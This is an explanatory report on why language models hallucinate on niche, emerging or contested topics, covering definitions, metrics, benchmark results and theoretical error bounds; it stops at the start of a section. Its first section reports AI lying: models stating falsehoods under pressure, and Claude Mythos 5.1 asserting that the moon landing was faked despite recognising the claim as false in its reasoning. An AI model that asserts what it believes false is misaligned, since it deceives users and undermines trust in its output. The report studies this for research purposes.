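# Reducing hallucination in language models on niche, emerging or contested topics

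## What are hallucinations, and how are they counted?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers are fluent and often correct, but some contain a hallucination, which is a plausible false statement that the model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example. The company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday.

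Models hallucinate more often when their training data contains little about a subject, the subject has changed recently, or sources disagree about it. A common remedy is to instruct or train a model to keep to well-established material and to flag or withhold anything it is unsure of. Judging that remedy requires knowing which false statements it could prevent and counting wrong answers separately from missing ones.

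### Hallucination and other false output

Lying differs from hallucination in that the speaker knows the statement is false. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends others to accept as true. Whether a language model can believe anything is open to dispute, so in place of a belief they use the answer that a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood. They then pressure the model to state something else and compare the two answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to give more accurate answers (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to lie more under pressure (a correlation of −0.60 with honesty), which suggests that hallucination and lying are separate in practice as well as in definition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report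 on tests of the company's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, includes a clear case of lying. Under instructions from a developer, Mythos 5.1 wrote that the moon landing was faked, although it identified the claim as false in its own reasoning text.

A model may also repeat a falsehood that people have often written, such as that humans use only a tenth of their brains. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around such errors, calls them "imitative falsehoods". The model has reproduced its training data faithfully, but the data are wrong. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does not count these errors as hallucinations, because it defines a hallucination as output that conflicts with the training data or with the user's text. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023. If it is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo, its answer is out of date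 but not hallucinated under this definition. Describing the stock of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist would be a hallucination.

The narrower definition is useful for diagnosis because a model that has learned a widespread error may show no uncertainty when repeating it. But the definition is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Most tests compare answers with the facts, as OpenAI's broader definition implies, so their error counts combine invented claims with outdated ones and errors repeated from training data.

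Misreading a supplied document is easier to detect. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary stating that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article stated that the agency approved it in 2019. Researchers often call such a contradiction an intrinsic hallucination, and an invention with no basis in the supplied text an extrinsic one. An intrinsic hallucination can be true. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a document wrongly places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town, the user asks what the document says, and the model answers Paris. The remedy examined here mainly targets errors made when a model answers from what it has learned, with no document to check against.

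### How a model acquires and uses information

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in huge amounts of text. In doing so, it picks up grammar, style and many facts. OpenAI points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The training data end at a date called the knowledge cutoff, so the model has learned nothing about later events. Anthropic gives a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.1, whose system card dates from September 2026.

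Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and reward it for responses that human raters or automatic graders prefer. At this stage a model can learn to say "I don't know", or it can learn to guess instead, because guessing scores better on a test that counts only correct answers. Developers and users can also steer a finished model through its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Prompts are easy to change but less effective than post-training. OpenAI noted in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), when describing its efforts to reduce flattery, that standing instructions affect a model's output less than post-training does.

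Retrieval means fetching documents, for example by web search, for the model to use when it answers. It can supply facts that the model never learned, whereas abstention only keeps the model from giving wrong answers. But retrieval can also cause errors, because the retrieved page may be wrong or the model may misread it. Learned knowledge still matters too, partly because many programs use a model without a search tool. Even with one, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of specialist knowledge, that a model needs some grasp of a field, such as the meaning of its acronyms, to search it well.

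### Niche, emerging and contested topics

A niche topic is one that few documents in the training data discuss. For example, the year a village school opened is fixed and undisputed, but perhaps only one local history page records it. An emerging topic is one whose facts are new or still changing, such as an airline's current rules on carrying spare batteries. Thousands of pages may discuss these rules, but most may describe last year's version. A contested topic is one on which informed people or sources disagree, such as whether homework helps young children. The training data contain plenty of material on this question, but it supports different answers.

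A subject can be niche, emerging and contested at once. When regulators have just approved a drug for a rare disease, for example, few documents may discuss it, trial results may still be coming in, and specialists may disagree about which patients should take it. Bang and colleagues list similar conditions among the sources of hallucination: little-documented facts, questions that need up-to-date knowledge, and contradictory training data.

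The conditions call for different answers. A model that cannot date the village school should say so. On homework, the useful answer describes the disagreement, so "I don't know" would be a poor reply even from a model that has learned all the research. On the airline's rules, the model may have learned an answer thoroughly and have no sign that it is out of date.

### The remedy and its two parts

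The first part of the remedy is restricting content to well-established material, meaning claims that many independent, reliable sources support. Asked about the new drug, a model following this rule would explain how the drug works and what regulators approved it for, but would leave out a benefit that only one small trial reported. The second part is expressing uncertainty, either with a flag, which states a claim but marks it as uncertain ("one small trial suggests that..."), or by abstention, which means declining to give a specific answer.

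Developers often use one instruction to ask a model to restrict content and express uncertainty, but these require different judgments. Restricting content depends on how well existing sources support a claim, while expressing uncertainty depends on how likely the model is to be right. A small model may not have learned the opening date of a bridge, even if that date is well documented. A model may also state a poorly supported rumour with high confidence. Readers can see when a model expresses uncertainty, but they usually cannot tell when it has left something out.

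Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that ordinary right-or-wrong scoring gives an answer no credit for expressing uncertainty or omitting doubtful details. Assessing the remedy's effects therefore requires better measures.

### Measures for short answers

Most of the evidence comes from short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the best-known collections, SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question needed a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time, and two people had to arrive at that answer independently. Question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong.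 SimpleQA therefore consists largely of obscure but settled facts. It is relevant to niche topics but excludes emerging and contested ones by design.

SimpleQA's automatic grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the model hedges it. For example, a response that names the right goalscorer in a football match but adds an unsure guess at a second, wrong one is marked incorrect. SimpleQA can therefore show the effect of abstaining but not of flagging uncertainty. Because each answer is a single fact, the model also has hardly any content to restrict.

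Five measures follow from these grades. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, the error rate is the share it answers wrongly, and the abstention rate is the share it declines to answer. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct, including abstentions. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

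OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two of its small models from 2025, both tested without web search, show how far these measures can diverge. Newer models have long since surpassed both, so the figures are only an illustration.

| Measure | Calculation | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 26% | 75% |
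| Abstention rate | declined ÷ all questions | 52% | 1% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) | 33% | 99% |
| Net score | % correct − % wrong | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini scores two points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini declines to answer about two-thirds of the questions it doesn't get right, whereas o4-mini declines almost none.

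Kalai and colleagues later ran the same comparison themselves and found the same pattern, though the rates differed by a few points. The GPT-5 model got 16.0% correct and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% correct and 76.8% wrong. They then told both models to guess if unsure, because only correct answers would earn credit. Both models answered nearly every question, and the GPT-5 model got slightly more correct (21.8% against 20.2%). Its accuracy had been lower in the ordinary test because it left more questions unanswered, not because it had less knowledge.

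No single measure is enough. In the results that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% of the questions correctly and 19.6% wrongly, and declined the rest. OpenAI's o1-preview got 42.7% right and 48.1% wrong. Haiku has a much lower hallucination rate (about 21% against 84%) but a worse net score (−14.5 against −5.4). A model that declined every question would score zero on both measures, and Jackson and colleagues calculated that it would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. Scores have since risen a long way. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 has a net score of 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect, on the public part of the same test. The net score also treats one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be correct. That weighting may suit trivia,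 but it doesn't suit questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

The term "hallucination rate" can also refer to different measures. The *GPT-5 System Card* uses it both for the 26% and 75% that appear above as error rates and for the share of factual claims that contain errors in longer answers. Two published hallucination rates are comparable only if they have the same denominator.

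### Long answers and stated confidence

A biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so researchers check each claim separately instead of giving the whole answer a single grade. Claim-level precision is the share of claims that are true, so an answer with 45 true claims out of 50 scores 90%. In OpenAI's version of this test, one model lists the claims in an answer, then uses web search to mark each as true, false or unsure. Such grading is imperfect. People who independently assessed claims from a similar automatic check on ChatGPT conversations agreed with the grader 75% of the time.

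Claim-level precision is better than SimpleQA for studying restricted content, because long answers contain details that a model can leave out. But it has the same weakness as the hallucination rate. If a biography with 45 true claims and five false ones is cut to five true claims, its precision rises from 90% to 100%, but it loses 40 true claims. A gain in precision therefore means little without a count of the true claims that remain.

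Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in language models by asking for a confidence percentage with each answer and, separately, by putting the same question to a model 100 times to see how often its most common answer recurred. Answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, but the models' stated confidence was consistently higher than their accuracy.

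A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate often. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence, which makes it perfectly calibrated. Calibration is useful for deciding which claims to flag or withhold. If a model is right as often when it reports 60% confidence as when it reports 90%, flags based on those figures don't help a reader choose which claims to check.

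## How much more often are models wrong about little-documented subjects?

Since 2022, several research teams have compared models' answers about well-documented and little-documented subjects. Models were consistently less accurate about the little-documented ones, often by a wide margin. The size of the gap varies with how researchers measure rarity and how readily a model declines to answer. All of these results concern niche topics. Most test neither part of the remedy, because the researchers only asked a question and recorded the answer.

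### Counting documents in the training data

The most direct measure of a fact's rarity is the number of documents in a model's training data that contain it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated this number for models with public training data. They could not search terabytes of text for every wording of a fact, so they counted documents that name both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The method is rough. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, a third contained the fact in question and another 27% contained something relevant.

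The counts still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Counting all documents that named the subject, whether or not they also named the answer, worked less well. That count can be high even for a little-documented fact if the fact is about a famous person, and it no longer predicted accuracy when fewer than five documents named both subject and answer.

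Questions about rare facts might be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered similar questions with the background text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This is a weak check, since obscure subjects have short Wikipedia articles in which an answer is easy to find. Retraining gave stronger evidence. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of trivia questions, about 30% of the collection. The second model did significantly worse on questions that many documents had covered. On questions that few documents had covered, the deletion made little difference because the first model had already done badly. Having fewer relevant documents therefore seems to cause the lower accuracy.

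### Popularity as a substitute

Few leading developers publish their training data, so other researchers have used popularity as a substitute for document counts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measures popularity by the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article. Its dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions of 16 kinds, such as who directed a film or what someone's occupation is. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A much smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, got 15% of those 4,000 right, so the larger model's advantage was mainly on popular subjects. The 19% may overstate what GPT-3 had learned about obscure subjects, because a model can often guess a nationality from a name, and "red" is a good guess when a question asks for a colour.

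*Head-to-Tail* (2023) counts wrong answers and abstentions separately, for 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general knowledge. It ranks subjects by popularity, measured by votes for films, ratings for books, citations or publication counts for academic subjects, and number of database entries for general knowledge. It then divides the ranking into three groups with equal total popularity. The "head" holds a few famous subjects, while the "tail" holds most of the rest, including 99.9% of the film and television titles. The prompt told each model to reply "unsure" if it was not confident. The table compares a 2023 version of ChatGPT with LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta. Its last column can be calculated from the others.

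| Model and group | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or no answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, head | 29.4% | 17.2% | 53.4% | 36.9% |
| ChatGPT, tail | 9.5% | 10.5% | 80.0% | 52.5% |
| LLaMA-33B, head | 26.0% | 72.8% | 1.2% | 73.7% |
| LLaMA-33B, tail | 8.8% | 88.6% | 2.6% | 91.0% |

ChatGPT's error rate was lower for obscure subjects than for famous ones because it replied "unsure" much more often about the obscure ones. When it did answer, it was wrong about half the time on obscure subjects and just over a third of the time on famous ones. LLaMA-33B hardly ever abstained, so when it didn't know the answer, it almost always gave a wrong one. The researchers suspected that post-training explained the difference between the two models. Both were given the same instruction to admit uncertainty, so such an instruction does not work equally well on every model.

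Long answers give a model more opportunities to go wrong. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid fact-checkers to compare each claim with Wikipedia. They measured rarity by how often a large body of text mentions the person or by the page views of the person's Wikipedia article, whichever was larger. The share of ChatGPT's claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. These figures exclude the 14% of biographies that ChatGPT declined to write.

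Some of the unconfirmed claims may have been true, since Wikipedia covers obscure people less fully. The researchers searched the rest of the web for 30 such claims about rarer people and found support for three, far too few to explain the drop. Precision also fell towards the end of each biography, probably in part because biographies open with basic details, such as nationality and profession, that more documents mention.

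All 183 people had Wikipedia pages, but many of the subjects users ask about do not. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected 7,917 names of people, places, products, software and other things from real conversations with a chatbot, and 52% had no Wikipedia page. They asked models for a paragraph about each and checked the claims automatically against web pages. All eight models in this comparison scored lower on subjects without a Wikipedia page, including two models that could search the web.

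Their score is strict, however, because a paragraph fails if it contains even one unsupported claim, and an abstention also counts as a failure. The drop therefore combines errors with refusals. A strict score can also be much lower than the share of claims that are supported. On the subjects that five leading models all answered, web pages supported 95% of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 40% of its paragraphs had no unsupported claims. In a sample that the researchers reviewed by hand, between a fifth and just over a quarter of the claims that the automatic checker had marked as unsupported were not errors.

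### Invented citations in literature reviews

Invented citations are easy to identify because a cited publication either exists or does not. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared invented citations across subjects within a single field. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one a general overview and the other a specialised review of digital treatments. Major depressive disorder is widely known and has a very large research literature, binge eating disorder has a moderate amount of research, and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, has less. Each prompt asked for about 2,000 words and at least 20 citations.

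GPT-4o produced 176 citations, and the researchers could find no real publication behind 35 of them (20%). They then checked details such as authors, year, volume and page numbers in the other 141.

| Disorder | Review | Citations | Invented | Real citations without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | General | 35 | 1 (3%) | 26 of 34 (76%) |
| Major depressive disorder | Specialised | 33 | 3 (9%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
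| Binge eating disorder | General | 36 | 6 (17%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Binge eating disorder | Specialised | 24 | 11 (46%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | General | 31 | 10 (32%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | Specialised | 17 | 4 (24%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |

Across its two reviews of each disorder, GPT-4o invented 6% of its citations for depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. Of the real citations, 64% were free of errors for depression, 60% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. The paper's abstract gives 59% for body dysmorphic disorder, but the table and main text both give 10 out of 34, and 59% does not fit the paper's total of 77 error-free citations. Overall, only 10 of the 48 citations (21%) for body dysmorphic disorder were both real and correct, compared with 41 of 68 (60%) for depression.

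The effect of a narrower question is less clear. GPT-4o invented 24% of citations in the specialised reviews and 17% in the general ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The specialised review was clearly worse for binge eating disorder, but the general review was worse for body dysmorphic disorder.

The study is small, with one review per prompt, and another run could have given different figures. Citations in the same review are unlikely to be independent, so the statistical tests probably overstate how certain the differences between disorders are. Researchers have run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression but only about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder, so the request for at least 20 citations may itself have encouraged invention. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current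 models.

GPT-4o attached a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, to 33 of its invented citations. Of those DOIs, 21 worked but led to unrelated articles, so checking only that the DOI works is not enough to catch an invented citation.

### Questions about things that do not exist

It is difficult to test models on large numbers of rare subjects because there are few sources to check the answers against. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about things that do not exist. Any details a model gives about them are invented, so a grader only has to decide whether the model answered or abstained. An invented concept is also an extreme case of a rare one, because no documents describe it.

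Jung and Gonen made the concepts sound plausible by recombining pieces of real ones. For example, they merged "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then put it in place of "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". For names of events and works, they joined a common pattern such as "Methods in" to a less common phrase such as "Intelligent Human". They discarded any result that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, which left 62,411 concepts. When they later searched the web for a sample of these, about 5% seemed to exist after all, but removing them barely changed the results.

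They put four kinds of question to six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. When asked whether an invented concept existed, the models treated it as real 16% of the time. When asked what it meant, which implies that it exists, they did so 33% of the time. Across all the questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave invented information 7% of the time, compared with 73% for Google's Gemma 3 12B. Wording had the same effect on Gemini 3.6 Flash, a more recent commercial model from Google, which was tested on a smaller set of invented terms. Its rates were 6% for questions about existence and 42% for questions about meaning. The models could not search the web in any of these tests. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search often abstain correctly, probably because the search finds nothing.

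To test whether invented concepts can stand in for rare ones, they also asked about real concepts. They counted a concept as rare if it appeared at most 15 times in the same document collection, and as common if it appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare concepts, but only 0.31 with those for common ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rates rose and fell exactly together.

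The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five types, such as admitting ignorance, suggesting a similar name or asking for more context. For the median model, about 9% of the abstentions on invented concepts would have to change type to match the mix of types for rare concepts, compared with about 43% to match the mix for common ones.

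This makes invented concepts a reasonable way to compare how readily models abstain on niche topics. The comparison does not show how often their answers about rare concepts are wrong, because a model may have learned something true from a handful of documents. A high abstention rate is also not always a good sign. Llama 3.1 8B gave the least invented information, but it also declined relatively often to answer questions about common concepts. Abstaining responses can contain errors too. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 of them by hand and found that 11 included false information about something related.

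### Where current models stand

The studies that measured popularity or document counts tested models that newer ones surpassed long ago. For current models, the best evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, which tests specialist knowledge in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models take the test without web search or other tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The test is therefore relevant to the second part of the remedy, expressing uncertainty, but it does not show how the models would behave without that instruction.

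When Jackson and colleagues introduced the test in November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%, and only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, the best being 4.8. By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% accuracy and a net score of 67 at its highest effort setting on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). An easier test does not explain the rise, because the newer version omits questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Memorisation of the published questions is also unlikely to explain it, because net scores on the published and unpublished questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

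The "fallback" label on Claude Fable 5.2's score means that another model may have answered some of the questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened with the earlier Claude Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in a broader set of tests, and that Artificial Analysis counted those answers in the score.

Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which means it answered 12% wrongly. It answered the remaining 9% only partly correctly or not at all. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57% (12 ÷ 21), the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer fully correctly. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between about 51% and 63%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard.

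Out of 1,000 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 790 correctly and 120 wrongly. It gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it does not get right, compared with about one in 25 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore gives at most about 40 wrong answers in 1,000, but it must also give far fewer correct ones than Claude Fable 5.2. Its accuracy cannot be much above 66%, because its net score would then exceed 64 and place it in the top three, which are all settings of Claude Fable 5.2. Someone who can check each answer may prefer Claude Fable 5.2, while someone who must act on answers without checking them may do better with Gemini 4 Carbon.

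Some very small models also have low hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B is close behind the Gemini models at 8%. In Jackson and colleagues' earlier rankings, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of all, at 1%.

These scores do not measure how much worse current models are on niche topics, because hard questions are not always about niche topics. Jackson and colleagues selected questions that only an expert should be able to answer and that challenged leading models, but they did not count how many documents contain each answer. A figure such as the heating value of coal coke may appear in many reference tables and still be hard to recall exactly. A question about an obscure subject can also be easy, for example when a person's name suggests their nationality. In 2022 Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times more than BLOOM, to do well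 on rare facts. The highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience has since doubled, but without document counts, there is no way to tell how much of that gain came from rare facts and how much from well-documented ones that earlier models had failed to learn.

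## Why do models invent an answer instead of admitting that they lack one?

A shortage of training data explains why a model lacks an answer, but not why it invents one. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of them abstained or asked for more context.

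The researchers trace such guesses to two stages of a model's development. Pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in what it has learned with plausible text. Developers then evaluate the model with tests that give better scores to models that guess. The researchers support the first claim with a mathematical proof and the second with an argument about incentives. Other researchers have begun to study directly what happens inside a model when it answers a question it should decline, which neither argument describes.

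### Judging statements and writing them

Models repeat some of the many falsehoods in their training data. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model would make errors even if every training text were true, because writing valid statements is at least as hard as telling them from invalid ones.

They begin by dividing all plausible texts into valid ones and errors. An abstention counts as valid. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, appearing in the same proportions as in the training data, and the other half are errors chosen at random. A language model can take this test without further training because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are E possible errors, a text passes as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and fails otherwise. The following inequality links the model's error rate when it writes to its misclassification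 rate on the test:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model writes texts above the cut-off and how often those texts occur in the training data.

A person's birthday that never appeared in the model's training data gives a simple example, if we leave abstentions aside. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. A model that has learned nothing about the date gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365, which is just below the cut-off, so every date is classified as an error. This misclassifies only the true date, but the true date makes up half the test, with the wrong dates making up the other half. The misclassification rate is therefore 50%, and δ is zero because no date lies above the cut-off. Doubling 50% and subtracting 1/364 gives a minimum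 error rate of 99.7%. A model that picks a day at random is also wrong 99.7% of the time.

The proof treats texts above and below the cut-off separately. Each error above the cut-off makes up at most 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/E, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. Valid texts below the cut-off are facts that the model has failed to learn. A well-calibrated model writes texts from this region as often as they appear in the training data. Valid texts from the region make up at most V/E of everything the model writes, so the rest of its output from the region must be errors.

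A model can escape the bound by being badly calibrated. One that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it is useless for predicting text and its δ is large. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the argument gives the example of a program that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise abstains, and concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. But pretraining tends to push δ towards zero, because if a model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions.

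The proof also holds when the training data contains many abstentions, so adding more of them doesn't solve the problem. A model that matches its data abstains about as often as the people who wrote the text, but their gaps in knowledge differ from the model's.

### Facts that appear only once

Misclassification rates are hard to know for real training data, but a simple count can replace them for facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived the first version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write such sentences. But a model that generates new sentences of this kind will nearly always state something false, because nothing in its training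 data determines who ate what.

The count comes from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating the chance that the next item in a sample will be new. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of later birthdays will likewise be new to the model. A calibrated model writes about unseen birthdays just as often, but has no way to choose the right date. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, less some small corrections.

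The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If ten celebrities' birthdays appear eight times each and twenty other people's appear once each, 20 of the 100 examples are singletons, so the rate is 20%, even though two-thirds of the people are singletons. The minimum error rate this implies is an average over questions in the same mix as the training data. If a model gets every celebrity right, someone who asks only about obscure people will see an error rate far higher than 20%.

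Country capitals, by contrast, each appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is practically zero and the bound sets no minimum error rate. Models do rarely get them wrong. They are also less likely to get Einstein's birthday wrong than a date that appears only in one local obituary.

In full, for N training examples, the bound is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

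E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, and the bound holds with at least 99% probability. For birthdays, 2/E is about half a percentage point. The next term is about 12 points with a million training examples but only half a point with a billion. A singleton rate of 20% therefore guarantees an error rate of about 8% with a million examples and 19% with a billion, before any allowance for miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learning method with an error rate of at most roughly the singleton rate, so the true minimum in this setting cannot be much higher.

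In this simplified setting, each question has one right answer, which is random, unrelated to the answers to other questions and can be written in only one way. The model later gets the same mix of questions as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where the data contain falsehoods, where people can word a fact in several ways or where the questions differ from those in training. Error rates should be lower where answers follow a pattern, as when someone's name is a clue to their nationality.

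These results apply to niche topics but not to emerging or contested ones, because the theory assumes that the world doesn't change and that answers are undisputed.

### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by training models on data whose singleton rate they controlled. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 records of its own. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

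If the models had been perfectly calibrated, the bound would have required an error rate of nearly 100% at the top of that range, about twice what they produced. Their error rate could be lower because their calibration worsened as singletons became more common. The birthday example, in which a singleton rate of 20% leads to an error rate of at least 20%, therefore depends on the model being well calibrated.

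The researchers then fine-tuned, or further trained, four older language models (two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2) on made-up biographies. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again made fewer false statements and learned faster when singleton rates were lower.

They also deliberately worsened the models' calibration while holding the singleton rate at about 28%. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which made the smallest T5 model overconfident about those facts. Its share of false statements fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, although ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly. This supports the theory's surprising implication that a worse-calibrated model can make fewer errors.

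GPT-2, by contrast, made more false statements when examples were repeated late in training and 8–10% fewer when they were repeated early. Today's chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how much they would improve. The method may also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often.

The experiments support the direction of the relationship better than its size. Miao and Kearns found that the size varied so much between models and datasets that they describe the relationship only qualitatively. All their models were small and learned structured facts instead of ordinary web text. The paper lists its reviewers as "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of the two researchers who proposed the theory, so a test by a more independent group would be useful.

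### Invented references

The bound applies only to pretrained models, but people mostly use models that have also been post-trained. Post-training can make calibration worse. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after post-training. A finished chatbot can therefore have an error rate below the bound for its pretrained version.

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but they are harder for the theory to explain. Authors list their publications on personal pages and CVs, and indexes and later papers repeat the details. Few publications should therefore be singletons, so the bound gives no reason to expect models to invent them.

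Kalai and colleagues reply that the bound is only a minimum and that errors can have other causes. A neural network may represent such facts poorly, which would make it less reliable than a database of the same titles. Kalai and Vempala had earlier suggested that limited capacity could be a cause, since a model's parameters must store much more than article titles. On their account, looking titles up in a database could help even if it contained nothing beyond the training data.

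Letter counting shows how a poor representation can cause errors. OpenAI's preprint describes asking DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model answered two or three each time. Models receive words in chunks, such as "EEP", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as the researchers assume, the difference in their answers comes from the models rather than the data.

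The reply about references is consistent with the mathematics. If no setting of a model's parameters can separate valid statements from errors, the inequality still applies, with the lowest misclassification rate the model's design allows. But Kalai and colleagues don't estimate that rate for references, so they can explain invented references only after the fact.

Evidence from document counts suggests that poor learning matters for many other facts too. In the tests by Kandpal and colleagues, accuracy kept rising well beyond ten relevant documents, even though a fact with ten documents is not a singleton. GPT-4o also invented more citations about the two less-researched disorders, even though most papers on them probably appear in several places. The singleton bound therefore covers only the extreme case for niche topics. Facts that the training data mention a few times are also at risk,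 but the theory does not predict by how much.

### Why guessing scores better

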